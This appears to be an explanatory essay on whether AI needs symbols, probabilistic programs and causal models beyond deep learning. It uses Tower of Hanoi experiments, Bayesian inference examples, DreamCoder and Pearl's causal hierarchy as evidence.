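Marcus also objected that Sutton's examples in the Bitter Lesson came from games, speech and object recognition, where the possible moves or labels are fixed in advance, while common sense is open-ended. When an air filter problem that nobody had practised for threatened the Apollo 13 crew, engineers had to improvise a solution. This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because language models trained by general methods handle a huge range of open-ended requests.

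The programme conflicts less with scaling if networks can learn symbols than if designers must supply them. Marcus accepts that a successful network might turn out to contain parts that work as variables and bindings, and he would count that as a victory for both symbols and networks. There are hints that networks learn something like this. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) found representations of objects' properties and relations in the hidden layers of a robot-control network, though this does not show that the network applies rules to them. Marcus disagrees more clearly with Sutton about the starting frameworks for space, time and causality, which Marcus wants designers to build in.

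### Ways to combine networks and symbols

Neurosymbolic systems combine deep learning with symbols and rules. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle used in much of the recent evidence, is convenient for comparing their main designs. It has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 255 for eight.

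In one design, a neural network suggests a move and a symbolic checker, written in a few lines of ordinary code, tests it against the rules. If the move is illegal, the checker returns an error and the network tries again. Every accepted move is therefore legal, even if the network is unreliable, but the checker cannot help if the network never suggests a good move. AlphaGo used a more elaborate version, in which networks suggested moves and evaluated positions while a tree search explored what could follow. Marcus notes that the networks played worse without the search. The geometry system AlphaGeometry also pairs a network with symbolic deduction, and coding agents such as Claude Code pair one with program tests.

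Another design uses the network only to translate a problem from words or pictures into a formal language, and a solver does the reasoning. For the Tower of Hanoi, the network would record where each disk is and where it should end up, and a planning program would find the moves. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies this design to simulated household tasks. A model that handles both images and text looks for the few facts that matter, writes them as a planning problem and passes it to a symbolic search. The system succeeded on 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another, far more than networks that acted directly.

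Translating a network's output into symbols doesn't correct the network's mistakes. In VLC, a system Chen, Vergari and Zhao describe in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly* (2026), a network recognizes digits in a picture and a logic circuit adds them. The circuit never makes an arithmetical error because addition is written as logical formulas, but if the network reads a 7 as a 1, the circuit will add the wrong numbers. Someone also has to write the rules, unless the system can learn them. Symbolic search can also be slow, and *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that this can delay a robot's actions.

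Designers can also build rules into the network itself, for example by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are birds, and for some photograph the network gives "raven" a probability of 0.9 but "bird" only 0.6. A simple penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, which gradient descent can reduce by raising the probability of "bird" or lowering that of "raven". This makes the network likely to follow the rule, but doesn't guarantee it.

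Researchers can also build symbolic structure into the architecture. *NS-VLA* (2026) splits a robot controller into a symbolic level, which selects the next basic action, and a neural level, which works out the movements. Once past the first action, the controller completed 57.9% of a set of long tasks, compared with 40.9% for general-purpose controllers.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding disks or other pieces without changing the rules. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, let the Claude and DeepSeek models use up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

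Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but its reasoning contained almost no correct solutions with eight or more disks. Close to the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This result best supports the case for symbols, because a conventional program that runs the algorithm correctly for three disks also runs it correctly for eight.

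Models also seemed to do better on familiar puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the river puzzle at that size.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had mistaken models' inability to write out long answers for a failure to reason. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. Eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, though, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The fallback explanation is that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

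Accuracy could also fall steeply because errors accumulate. A model with a 0.1% chance of error on each token would produce 2,550 tokens without a mistake only about 8% of the time. But a constant error rate would not explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

Lawsen did find one clear flaw. The study marked models down for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but that version has no solution. This doesn't affect the models' failures on smaller versions.

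The dispute over tools matters more. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for solid statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. A computer also has to run the program, so a symbolic method produces the exact moves.

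Supporters of hybrids can therefore claim Lawsen's result as evidence for their side. Supporters of deep learning can answer that people also use computers for long calculations, and that the model wrote the program itself. Networks can also learn to use simpler tools. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained networks on examples of long addition done by moving pointers along the digits and tracking the carry. It reports that such tool use lets networks handle longer problems than those in their training data.

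In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus considers the replies to Apple weak and dismisses Lawsen's as an error-ridden joke. For him, the main lesson is that LLMs are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms. Apple's experiment supports that conclusion for models from early 2025 that had to write out every move. It is much weaker evidence that designers must build in a special reasoning component, because a general tool for running code would have been enough.

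### The Tufts robot experiment

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a network on a physical version of the same puzzle. A simulated robot arm had to move numbered blocks between three platforms, never putting a larger block on a smaller one. The network was π0, a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The researchers fine-tuned one copy to respond to "Play Towers of Hanoi". They trained another to follow single-step instructions and gave it a correct plan.

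The hybrid first inferred planning rules from demonstrations of block stacking. In each test, a network located the blocks, a conventional planner worked out the moves, and small trained networks controlled the arm for each step. The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations, none of which showed a solution to the puzzle, while π0 learned from 300 that included complete games.

| | Hybrid | π0 on its own | π0 with correct plans |
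|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | about 40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

None of the systems had trained on the four-block puzzle, but the hybrid could still plan for it because its rules used variables. Lorang and colleagues developed the hybrid's design. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang et al., 2025) gives a rule that the design learned for the Tower of Hanoi. To move x₂ from x₃ to x₁, both x₁ and x₂ must be clear on top, and x₁ must be larger than x₂. The rule does not depend on the number of blocks. π0, by contrast, appeared to repeat the movements for three blocks, starting by moving the top block to the wrong platform.

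The three-block result is weaker evidence for adding symbols. Matthias Scheutz, who runs the laboratory, told SciTechDaily, for its article *100x Less Power*, that rules reduce trial and error in learning. But the paper attributes π0's failures mainly to poor execution, such as missed grasps, and only secondarily to getting the sequence wrong. A rough calculation is consistent with this. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves, and a robot that succeeds at 87% of single moves would complete seven in a row about 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. The match is partly coincidence, since π0's failures clustered early in the game. Still, the copy of π0 that received a correct plan never finished a game, though the plan should have helped if planning had been the main obstacle.

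The hybrid differed from π0 in more than its planner. It had a separate block detector, and its controllers received each block's position relative to the gripper, which probably made grasping easier. The experiment therefore compares two whole designs and cannot show how much the symbols contributed. Duggan and colleagues also kept a default setting in π0's training software that did not suit their data, although they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern of results.

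The hybrid was also built for this kind of task. People labelled the steps in its demonstrations, and a user had to specify the start and goal of each game. The design isn't limited to one puzzle, since Lorang and colleagues had also used it to fit nuts onto pegs and to move pallets with a forklift, but each task needed its own demonstrations. Marcus himself calls the Tufts model "purpose-built" and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each occasion requires.

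A more general model can already do much of the planning. Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and goal, explained the rules, and asked for a list of moves. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models completed a robot Tower of Hanoi over several trials using a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects and how they were arranged.

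## The case for probabilistic programs

Most everyday reasoning starts from incomplete evidence, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it rained overnight. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the rules are exact and the player can see the whole puzzle. Joshua Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka at MIT, Noah Goodman at Stanford, Brenden Lake at New York University and others think inference from incomplete evidence is central to intelligence. In their view, thinking consists largely of building models of how things came about and using them to infer causes from effects.

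*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts models of causes with pattern recognition, which looks for features that predict a label or a reward. A pattern recognizer might learn that streets are often wet when people carry umbrellas. A model of causes can also answer questions about situations that never happened, such as whether the street would still be wet if everyone had left their umbrellas at home.

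These researchers write such models as probabilistic programs, like the earlier example of flu and fever. They hope to make inference as routine as training a network. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) argues that much of deep learning's rapid progress came from software that calculates gradients automatically, because researchers could try a new network without doing the calculus by hand. Probabilistic programming languages are meant to save the same kind of work, because one inference algorithm can handle many models.

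### A program for a suspicious coin

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a coin is fair and a 10% chance that it is a trick coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It then lands heads five times in a row. A probabilistic program for this needs two special instructions, "sample", which makes a random choice, and "observe", which ties part of the program to the data:

```
trick = sample(true with probability 0.1)
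p = 0.9 if trick, otherwise 0.5
repeat 5 times:
    observe(heads, from a coin with heads probability p)
return trick
```

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. It multiplies the probability that each cause had beforehand (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if that cause is the real one (the likelihood), then divides by the total for all the causes:

$$P(\text{trick} \mid \text{5 heads}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^5}{0.1 \times 0.9^5 + 0.9 \times 0.5^5} = \frac{0.0590}{0.0590 + 0.0281} \approx 0.68$$

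This result is the posterior probability. Five heads have raised the chance of a trick coin from 10% to 68%, and the chance of heads on the next flip is now 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5, or about 77%.

A computer can get the same answer without the formula by simulating the choice of coin and the flips many times. In 100,000 runs, it picks the fair coin about 90,000 times, and about 2,810 of those runs produce five heads. It picks the trick coin in the other 10,000 or so, and about 5,900 of those produce five heads. If the computer throws away every run that does not match the data, the trick coin accounts for 5,900 of the remaining 8,710, which is again 68%. This method, called rejection sampling, works for any program that can simulate the data. To allow for a third kind of coin, someone only has to add it to the program.

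### Inference in larger programs

Only about 9% of the runs matched in this example, and the number wasted for each match grows quickly with the amount of data. For one particular sequence of 50 flips with 25 heads, fewer than one run in a quadrillion would match.

Importance sampling keeps every run but gives it a weight. In the simplest version, the program picks a coin, and the algorithm calculates how probable the observed flips are with that coin instead of simulating them. Each run with a fair coin gets a weight of 0.031, and each run with a trick coin gets 0.590. If 900 of 1,000 runs pick the fair coin, their weights total about 28, and the weights of the 100 trick coin runs total about 59, so the trick coin's share is 59/87, or 68%. The algorithm can also draw its guesses from a distribution other than the prior, called a proposal distribution, as long as it adjusts the weights to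 compensate, and a good proposal greatly reduces the computation needed.

Without one, importance sampling is still what van de Meent and colleagues call "guess and check". The chance of guessing every hidden choice well falls exponentially with the number of choices. If a program has 30 hidden choices and each guess has an even chance of being reasonable, about one run in a billion will make reasonable guesses for all of them.

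Markov chain Monte Carlo improves on an existing guess instead of starting again. It takes one complete run, changes a choice and compares the new run with the old one. If the algorithm draws its changes from the prior, it always accepts a change that makes the data more probable. It accepts a change that makes the data less probable with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. It always accepts a proposed switch from the fair coin to the trick coin, but accepts a switch back only about 5% of the time (0.031/0.590). Over many runs of this step, it is on the trick coin about 68% of the time. In a large program, it can keep 29 good choices while changing the thirtieth, but it may get stuck if a better explanation requires several changes at once.

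Sequential Monte Carlo processes the data one piece at a time. It starts with a population of runs, known as particles, and weights them after each observation. It then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. If 10% of the particles start with the trick coin, the share rises to about 17%, 26%, 39%, 54% and 68% over the five heads. The method is useful for problems such as following a car through a video, because it drops bad guesses about the early frames before it processes the later ones.

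These algorithms are least effective when the program itself is unknown. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, calculating probabilities for a whole space of programs is usually intractable, and finding even one good program often is too.

### Learning a character from one example

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015, made the search manageable by handling only handwritten characters. As the review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, BPL represents each character as a program that draws it. The program picks basic pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes and arranges the strokes relative to one another. Running it again produces the same character with small variations, like those in a person's handwriting. To recognize a new character, BPL searches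 for programs that could have drawn the one example it has, then calculates how well those programs account for each candidate.

The three researchers tested this on Omniglot, their collection of characters from 50 alphabets. The test shows one image of an unfamiliar character and asks for the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, report that people were wrong at most 4.5% of the time, and would probably have done better if they had been less hurried or had an incentive to be accurate. The error rates for machines depended on how many other alphabets they had trained on:

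| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | about 30% |

The prototypical network, a later design, did poorly with five alphabets even though it is trained on thousands of small one-example tests. BPL gained little from the additional 25 alphabets. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) noted that BPL had held the best result on this version of the test among systems that did not use artificially enlarged training sets.

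Networks did much better with larger training sets. When researchers made extra characters by rotating the existing ones, the prototypical network's error rate fell to 6.0%. Another network, trained on distorted images as well, reached 1.5%, which is better than BPL. Lake and colleagues object that most people learn to read only one or a few alphabets, so a network's success after training on so many is little evidence of how people learn. That is a reasonable point about human learning, but a developer who only wants a working system can make more data.

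BPL could also generate characters. Judges correctly told its drawings from people's 52% of the time when it drew new examples of a character, and 49% of the time when it invented new characters in the style of an alphabet. Guessing would give 50%. The classification networks could not do either task.

The comparison somewhat favors BPL, which trained on recordings of people's pen movements, while the networks trained only on finished images. BPL also has a built-in assumption that characters consist of strokes. The networks date from 2015 to 2018 and trained only on Omniglot, so their results do not show how a large model already trained on many of the world's scripts would do.

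### The ingredients of a mind

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* generalizes from cases like this to a list of ingredients that human-like intelligence needs. One of its main examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning system, trained on about 924 hours of play for each game. Tenenbaum and his co-author Tomer Ullman watched about two minutes of expert play, practised for 20 minutes at most and scored 6,710 and 7,810 points. The human expert in the original DQN study averaged 4,335. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

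Part of the explanation may be intuitive physics. Infants as young as two months expect objects to keep existing, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. Tenenbaum and others have suggested that people run something like the physics engine in a video game. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes their model, which samples uncertain details of a scene, such as the forces on its objects, simulates what would happen in each case and combines the outcomes. The fraction of simulations in which a tower of blocks falls is the estimated probability that it will fall. PhysNet, a network from Facebook, matched people's judgments of real block towers but needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to answer that single question about towers of two to four blocks. A simulator can also estimate what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks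 together.

Intuitive psychology is the equivalent for people and animals. If a woman blocks someone's way to a box, an observer will probably think she is being unhelpful. If the box contains something dangerous that the other person doesn't know about, the same movement looks protective. A list of visual cues would need another exception for every such case. A model in which people act on their beliefs to achieve their goals handles both, because an observer can use it to work backwards from the action to the likely belief or goal.

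The other ingredients concern learning. A causal model represents the process that produced the data, as BPL does with pen strokes. Compositionality means building new concepts out of familiar parts, so that someone can understand an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle as wheels, a platform and handlebars. Learning to learn means using earlier tasks to speed up later ones. For instance, BPL can use the characters it has already learned to estimate how much people's versions of a new character vary, which a single example cannot show.

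This list may be compatible with the scaling view, because *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* says that the ingredients could be innate, learned or a mixture, and that networks might acquire them. One reviewer objected that people come to Frostbite with years of experience while DQN starts from scratch. The paper agrees, and replies that a human-like machine should also start with rich knowledge. Pretraining is one way to provide it. Today's language models can be given a new goal in a sentence without retraining, so the 2016 criticism of DQN does not apply to them in the same form. The stronger remaining claim is that people reason with explicit causal models, and that a machine would reason more reliably if it did too.

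### Learning the parts of a program

The main practical weakness of the approach is that someone has to write the program. BPL's model of strokes cannot be applied to block towers, and a model of block towers cannot explain why someone is late for lunch. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) favours the approach but acknowledges the longstanding criticism that researchers build a special representation for each subject without showing how it would extend to everything people know. Scaling has a clear advantage here, since nobody has to describe each subject to a language model in advance.

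DreamCoder tackles this problem by learning its own programming vocabulary. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, start it with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, each specified by a handful of examples. It then repeats a cycle with three phases:

1. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try.
2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions, rewriting them if necessary to reveal what they have in common. It adds a piece to its library if that makes the library and solutions shorter overall.
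3. In the dreaming phase, it makes up new problems by assembling random programs from the library, and trains the network on these as well as on its past solutions.

DreamCoder built up its library by using each function it learned to write the next. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number in a list, and used that to find the nth largest. Its program for sorting a list takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. DreamCoder found this program, which needs five function calls with the library, in under ten minutes. Written with only the original operations, the program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

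The difference is so large because the number of candidate programs is roughly the number of plausible operations at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With ten plausible operations, there are 10³² programs of 32 steps but only 100,000 of five. The library makes programs shorter, while the network reduces the number of operations worth trying. If it cuts them from ten to four, only 1,024 five-step programs remain.

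DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, given ten minutes for each. It also found 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, after working out vector operations that many of them share. Removing either the neural network or the library learning reduced its performance.

DreamCoder is good evidence that a system can learn symbolic parts instead of having designers write them all. But people still chose the starting operations, prepared each collection of tasks and adapted the network to the type of input. Training for one subject usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, and DreamCoder could not use what people have already written about the subject, whereas a language model starts with that knowledge.

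### Language models that write the program

The 2023 paper by Wong and colleagues therefore uses an LLM to write the program by translating sentences into a probabilistic programming language. A separate inference algorithm then draws the conclusions. The paper demonstrates this approach with tug-of-war matches, family trees, physical scenes and people's plans, but does not test it. It also criticizes the usual practice of giving an LLM a separate tool for each weakness, which it calls a "menagerie of bespoke representations and tools", and proposes one general language for thought instead. However, some of its examples still call a special tool, either a physics simulator or a planner.

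*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) built a more complete version and compared it with people. Participants read short stories about sports, then estimated how strong the athletes were, how hard each had tried and who would win a new match. In one story, Peyton loses three tug-of-war matches, each with a different partner.

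The system's LLM, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates the results and questions into code. It then drafts eight descriptions of the relevant background knowledge, including which variables depend on which (in effect, a causal graph), and picks the one it scores highest. It writes a full program from this description. A typical program gives each athlete a fixed strength and an effort that varies between matches, combines these into a pull for each team, and declares the team with the greater pull the winner. The computer then runs the program repeatedly and keeps the runs that match the reported results, as in the coin example.

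Wong and colleagues ran three experiments, each leaving more for the reader to fill in than the last. In the first, 78 participants read detailed explanations of how strength and effort affect the result, and in the second, 80 participants read much vaguer ones. For the third, the researchers asked other people to add details that would change their predictions, and 20 new participants judged the results. One detail, which no model written in advance would have included, was that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. For this story, the LLM wrote a program that gave athletes a 5% chance of such an injury in any match and reduced an injured athlete's strength by 30% in later ones.

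In all three experiments, the system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same LLM without a program usually matched people less closely, even when it reasoned step by step, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. In the biathlon stories, however, the two did about equally well. The LLM on its own often seemed to give surprising results too much weight. If a fast runner lost once to a slow one, it might rate the slow runner as just as fast or faster, despite all the other results. An explicit model can explain a single odd result by a lack of effort that day.

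The system had trouble inventing concepts that its example programs lacked. It could not properly represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it code for ordering events in time. Inference was also slow, so the researchers used 500 matching runs per program in the third experiment, half as many as in the others.

These results weaken the case for writing models by hand, since the LLM supplied the knowledge and people supplied only a general language, some examples and an inference algorithm. The results give more support to keeping explicit inference, although they measure a system's resemblance to people rather than its accuracy. Wong and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, which they expect would both answer better on its own and write better programs.

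### Inference over ideas in words and code

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM inside the inference algorithm. Each hypothesis has an English description and a Python version. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior, and running the Python shows how well the hypothesis fits the data. The algorithm is a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which an LLM proposes revisions to the current hypotheses after each new example. The LLM thus provides the good proposal distribution that guess-and-check methods lack.

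The new system needed far less search than an earlier symbolic system. In one set of tests, people had learned from examples 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. The earlier system, which used a programming language designed for the task, considered up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new system made five proposals each time and predicted much better which rules people would find hard.

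The system also reproduced some human mistakes. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick with it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same answer in either order if the examples were independent. The system showed the same order effect, probably because it keeps only a limited number of hypotheses and may drop the right one early. This effect makes the system a better model of human thought, but it is a defect in an AI system.

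Keeping several hypotheses also helps a system decide what to test next. Suppose the remaining possibilities are "multiples of three" and "numbers around 30". Asking about 90 would distinguish them, but asking about 30 wouldn't, because it fits both. Piriyakulkij and colleagues have the LLM suggest experiments, then choose the one expected to provide the most information. In a simulated shopping task, this led to more informative questions than prompting an LLM directly. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) similarly samples programs from an LLM, weights them against the data and uses the weights to choose the next query. It treats programs that behave identically as one hypothesis, so that a hypothesis doesn't gain weight merely because it can be written in many ways.

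Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that LLMs alone neither solved the list problems nor matched people's behaviour. They deliberately left out reasoning models, arguing that reinforcement learning trains these to give one best answer rather than a range of plausible ones. That is sensible for a study of human thought, but it means the study doesn't show whether a current reasoning model would need the separate inference algorithm. Such a model might write and run its own simulation with an ordinary code tool, or it might learn to approximate Bayesian inference in its weights, as some researchers have tried to show with smaller networks.

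## The case for graphs and causal models

Wong and colleagues' system drafted what was in effect a causal graph before it wrote each program. Researchers use graphs in at least three very different ways. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A graph neural network passes information along the links of a graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a "born in" link from a person to a city. Of these, causal graphs provide the strongest argument that deep learning is not enough.

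### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal graphs grew out of Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. A Bayesian network gives each variable a probability that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of these:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

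In a Bayesian network with an arrow from flu to fever, the probability that a patient has both is the probability of flu times the probability of fever given flu. Reversing the arrow gives the same number, as the probability of fever times the probability of flu given fever. The two graphs make different predictions only when someone intervenes. The reversed graph wrongly implies that bringing down a fever with an ice bath would make flu less likely. A Bayesian network is causal if it also correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

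Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- **Seeing:** What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- **Doing:** Will taking an aspirin cure this headache?
- **Imagining:** Was it the aspirin that cured the headache, or would it have gone away anyway?

In general, nobody can answer a question at one level with information from the levels below it.

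### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of the patients with some illness have a severe case and half have a mild one. Doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Share who take the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 30% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points whether or not a case is severe, but it looks harmful if we simply compare the patients who took it with those who didn't. Of those who took it, 80% had a severe case, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. Only 20% of the others had a severe case, so their recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. The comparison is misleading because severity affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

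The causal graph has arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery and from the drug to recovery. If researchers assigned the drug to everyone, severity would no longer affect who takes it, so that arrow disappears and the others stay. The calculation then weights mild and severe cases by their shares of all patients. The notation "do" marks an intervention, and s stands for severity:

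$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_{s} P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}, s)\,P(s) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

If nobody took the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

This correction is right only if the graph is right. Suppose the doctors recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the drug had turned mild cases into severe ones. The arrow would then run from the drug to severity. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the simple comparison would be correct, and the drug would cut recovery from 70% to 50%. The table would be the same under either graph, so a larger sample would not help anyone choose between them.

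### What passive data cannot settle

Pearl concludes that nobody can work out the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". The missing information has to come from experiments or from causal assumptions, such as the assumption that severity came before the drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that for any causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but different effects for some intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of the same problem in tasks that involve a series of decisions.

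Statisticians widely accept Pearl's point about assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Some of these assumptions are fairly mild. For example, researchers can often recover part of a causal graph from observations if they assume that the patterns of independence in the data are not coincidences.

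Similarly, an experiment may not show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random, and half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both explanations fit the results. If a patient took the drug and died, the first explanation implies that she would have died anyway, and the second that she would have lived. No trial can settle this, because the same patient can't both take the drug and go without it.

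Pearl also drew a much stronger conclusion about AI. He argued that the learning systems of 2018 could not reason about interventions, whatever objective they optimized, and so could not be the basis for human-level intelligence. He proposed giving machines causal models. In his scheme, the system starts with assumptions in the form of a graph, and an algorithm either derives a formula that answers a given question or reports that none exists. Deep learning can then help estimate the numbers in the formula.

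The proof limits what any learner, not just a neural network, can conclude from a given kind of data. A symbolic program that had only the table of patients would face the same limit. Pearl's scheme overcomes it by taking causal assumptions as an extra input. A neural network could also overcome it if it obtained the missing information in some other way.

### Learning about causes from text and action

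*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replies to Pearl that passive data need not be purely observational. Much of the text that language models train on reports experiments, and the results of a drug trial are still experimental when a model reads about them. In the example above, a report of a randomized trial with recovery rates of 65% and 55% would supply what the table lacked. Text also states many causal assumptions directly, for instance that doctors prescribe a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

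A model can also run experiments of its own. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to experiment just by imitating an expert program. Each training example involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. D never affected E in training but strongly affected it in the tests, and the network had to discover this by experimenting. It came close to the best possible score, and its choices matched the expert's better than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

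These systems were tiny compared with real problems, and the network had good experiments to copy. Lampinen and colleagues also tested the language model Chinchilla, with no training beyond pretraining, in a game about finding which feature of an object mattered. After four worked examples, it could identify a feature that had not mattered in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

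Today's leading models have many more opportunities to act, because they learn by reinforcement, run programs and see the results. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves list reinforcement learning under "doing" rather than "seeing". So Pearl's argument is strongest against systems that only observe, and few leading systems are now limited to that. The argument still matters where nobody has published the relevant experiment and running it would be too slow, expensive or unethical.

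### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to cope with change, regardless of how it acquired that knowledge.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment and makes a decision. Its regret is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible agent. Someone then intervenes in the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent about the change but gives it no chance to retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, if the agent has low regret after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them, an outsider could reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. The model covers every variable that affects the agent's success, even those the agent cannot observe, and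 it becomes exact as the regret falls to zero. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any of these interventions.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision switches. An agent might, for instance, only have to predict whether a patient will recover. Every patient gets the drug from the earlier example, but an unrelated accident prevents a random share of them from recovering. The best prediction switches from "will recover" to "won't recover" when the overall chance of recovery drops below 50%. This happens when the accident affects about 23% of patients, because 0.65 × 0.77 is about 0.5. If nobody gets the drug, the switch happens at about 9%, because 0.55 × 0.91 is about 0.5. An outsider could use these two switching points to work out both recovery rates, and therefore the drug's effect.

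The theorem supports Pearl's view that robust intelligence requires causal knowledge. An agent that has learned only correlations will do badly after some interventions. But the theorem holds for any architecture and training method. The knowledge could be spread across a neural network's weights, with no part of the network resembling a causal graph, so the theorem gives no reason to think that designers must build one in.

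It also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, which is the problem Pearl raised. Their condition is very demanding, since nobody copes well with every possible change to their surroundings. An agent that handles fewer changes may need only part of the causal model.

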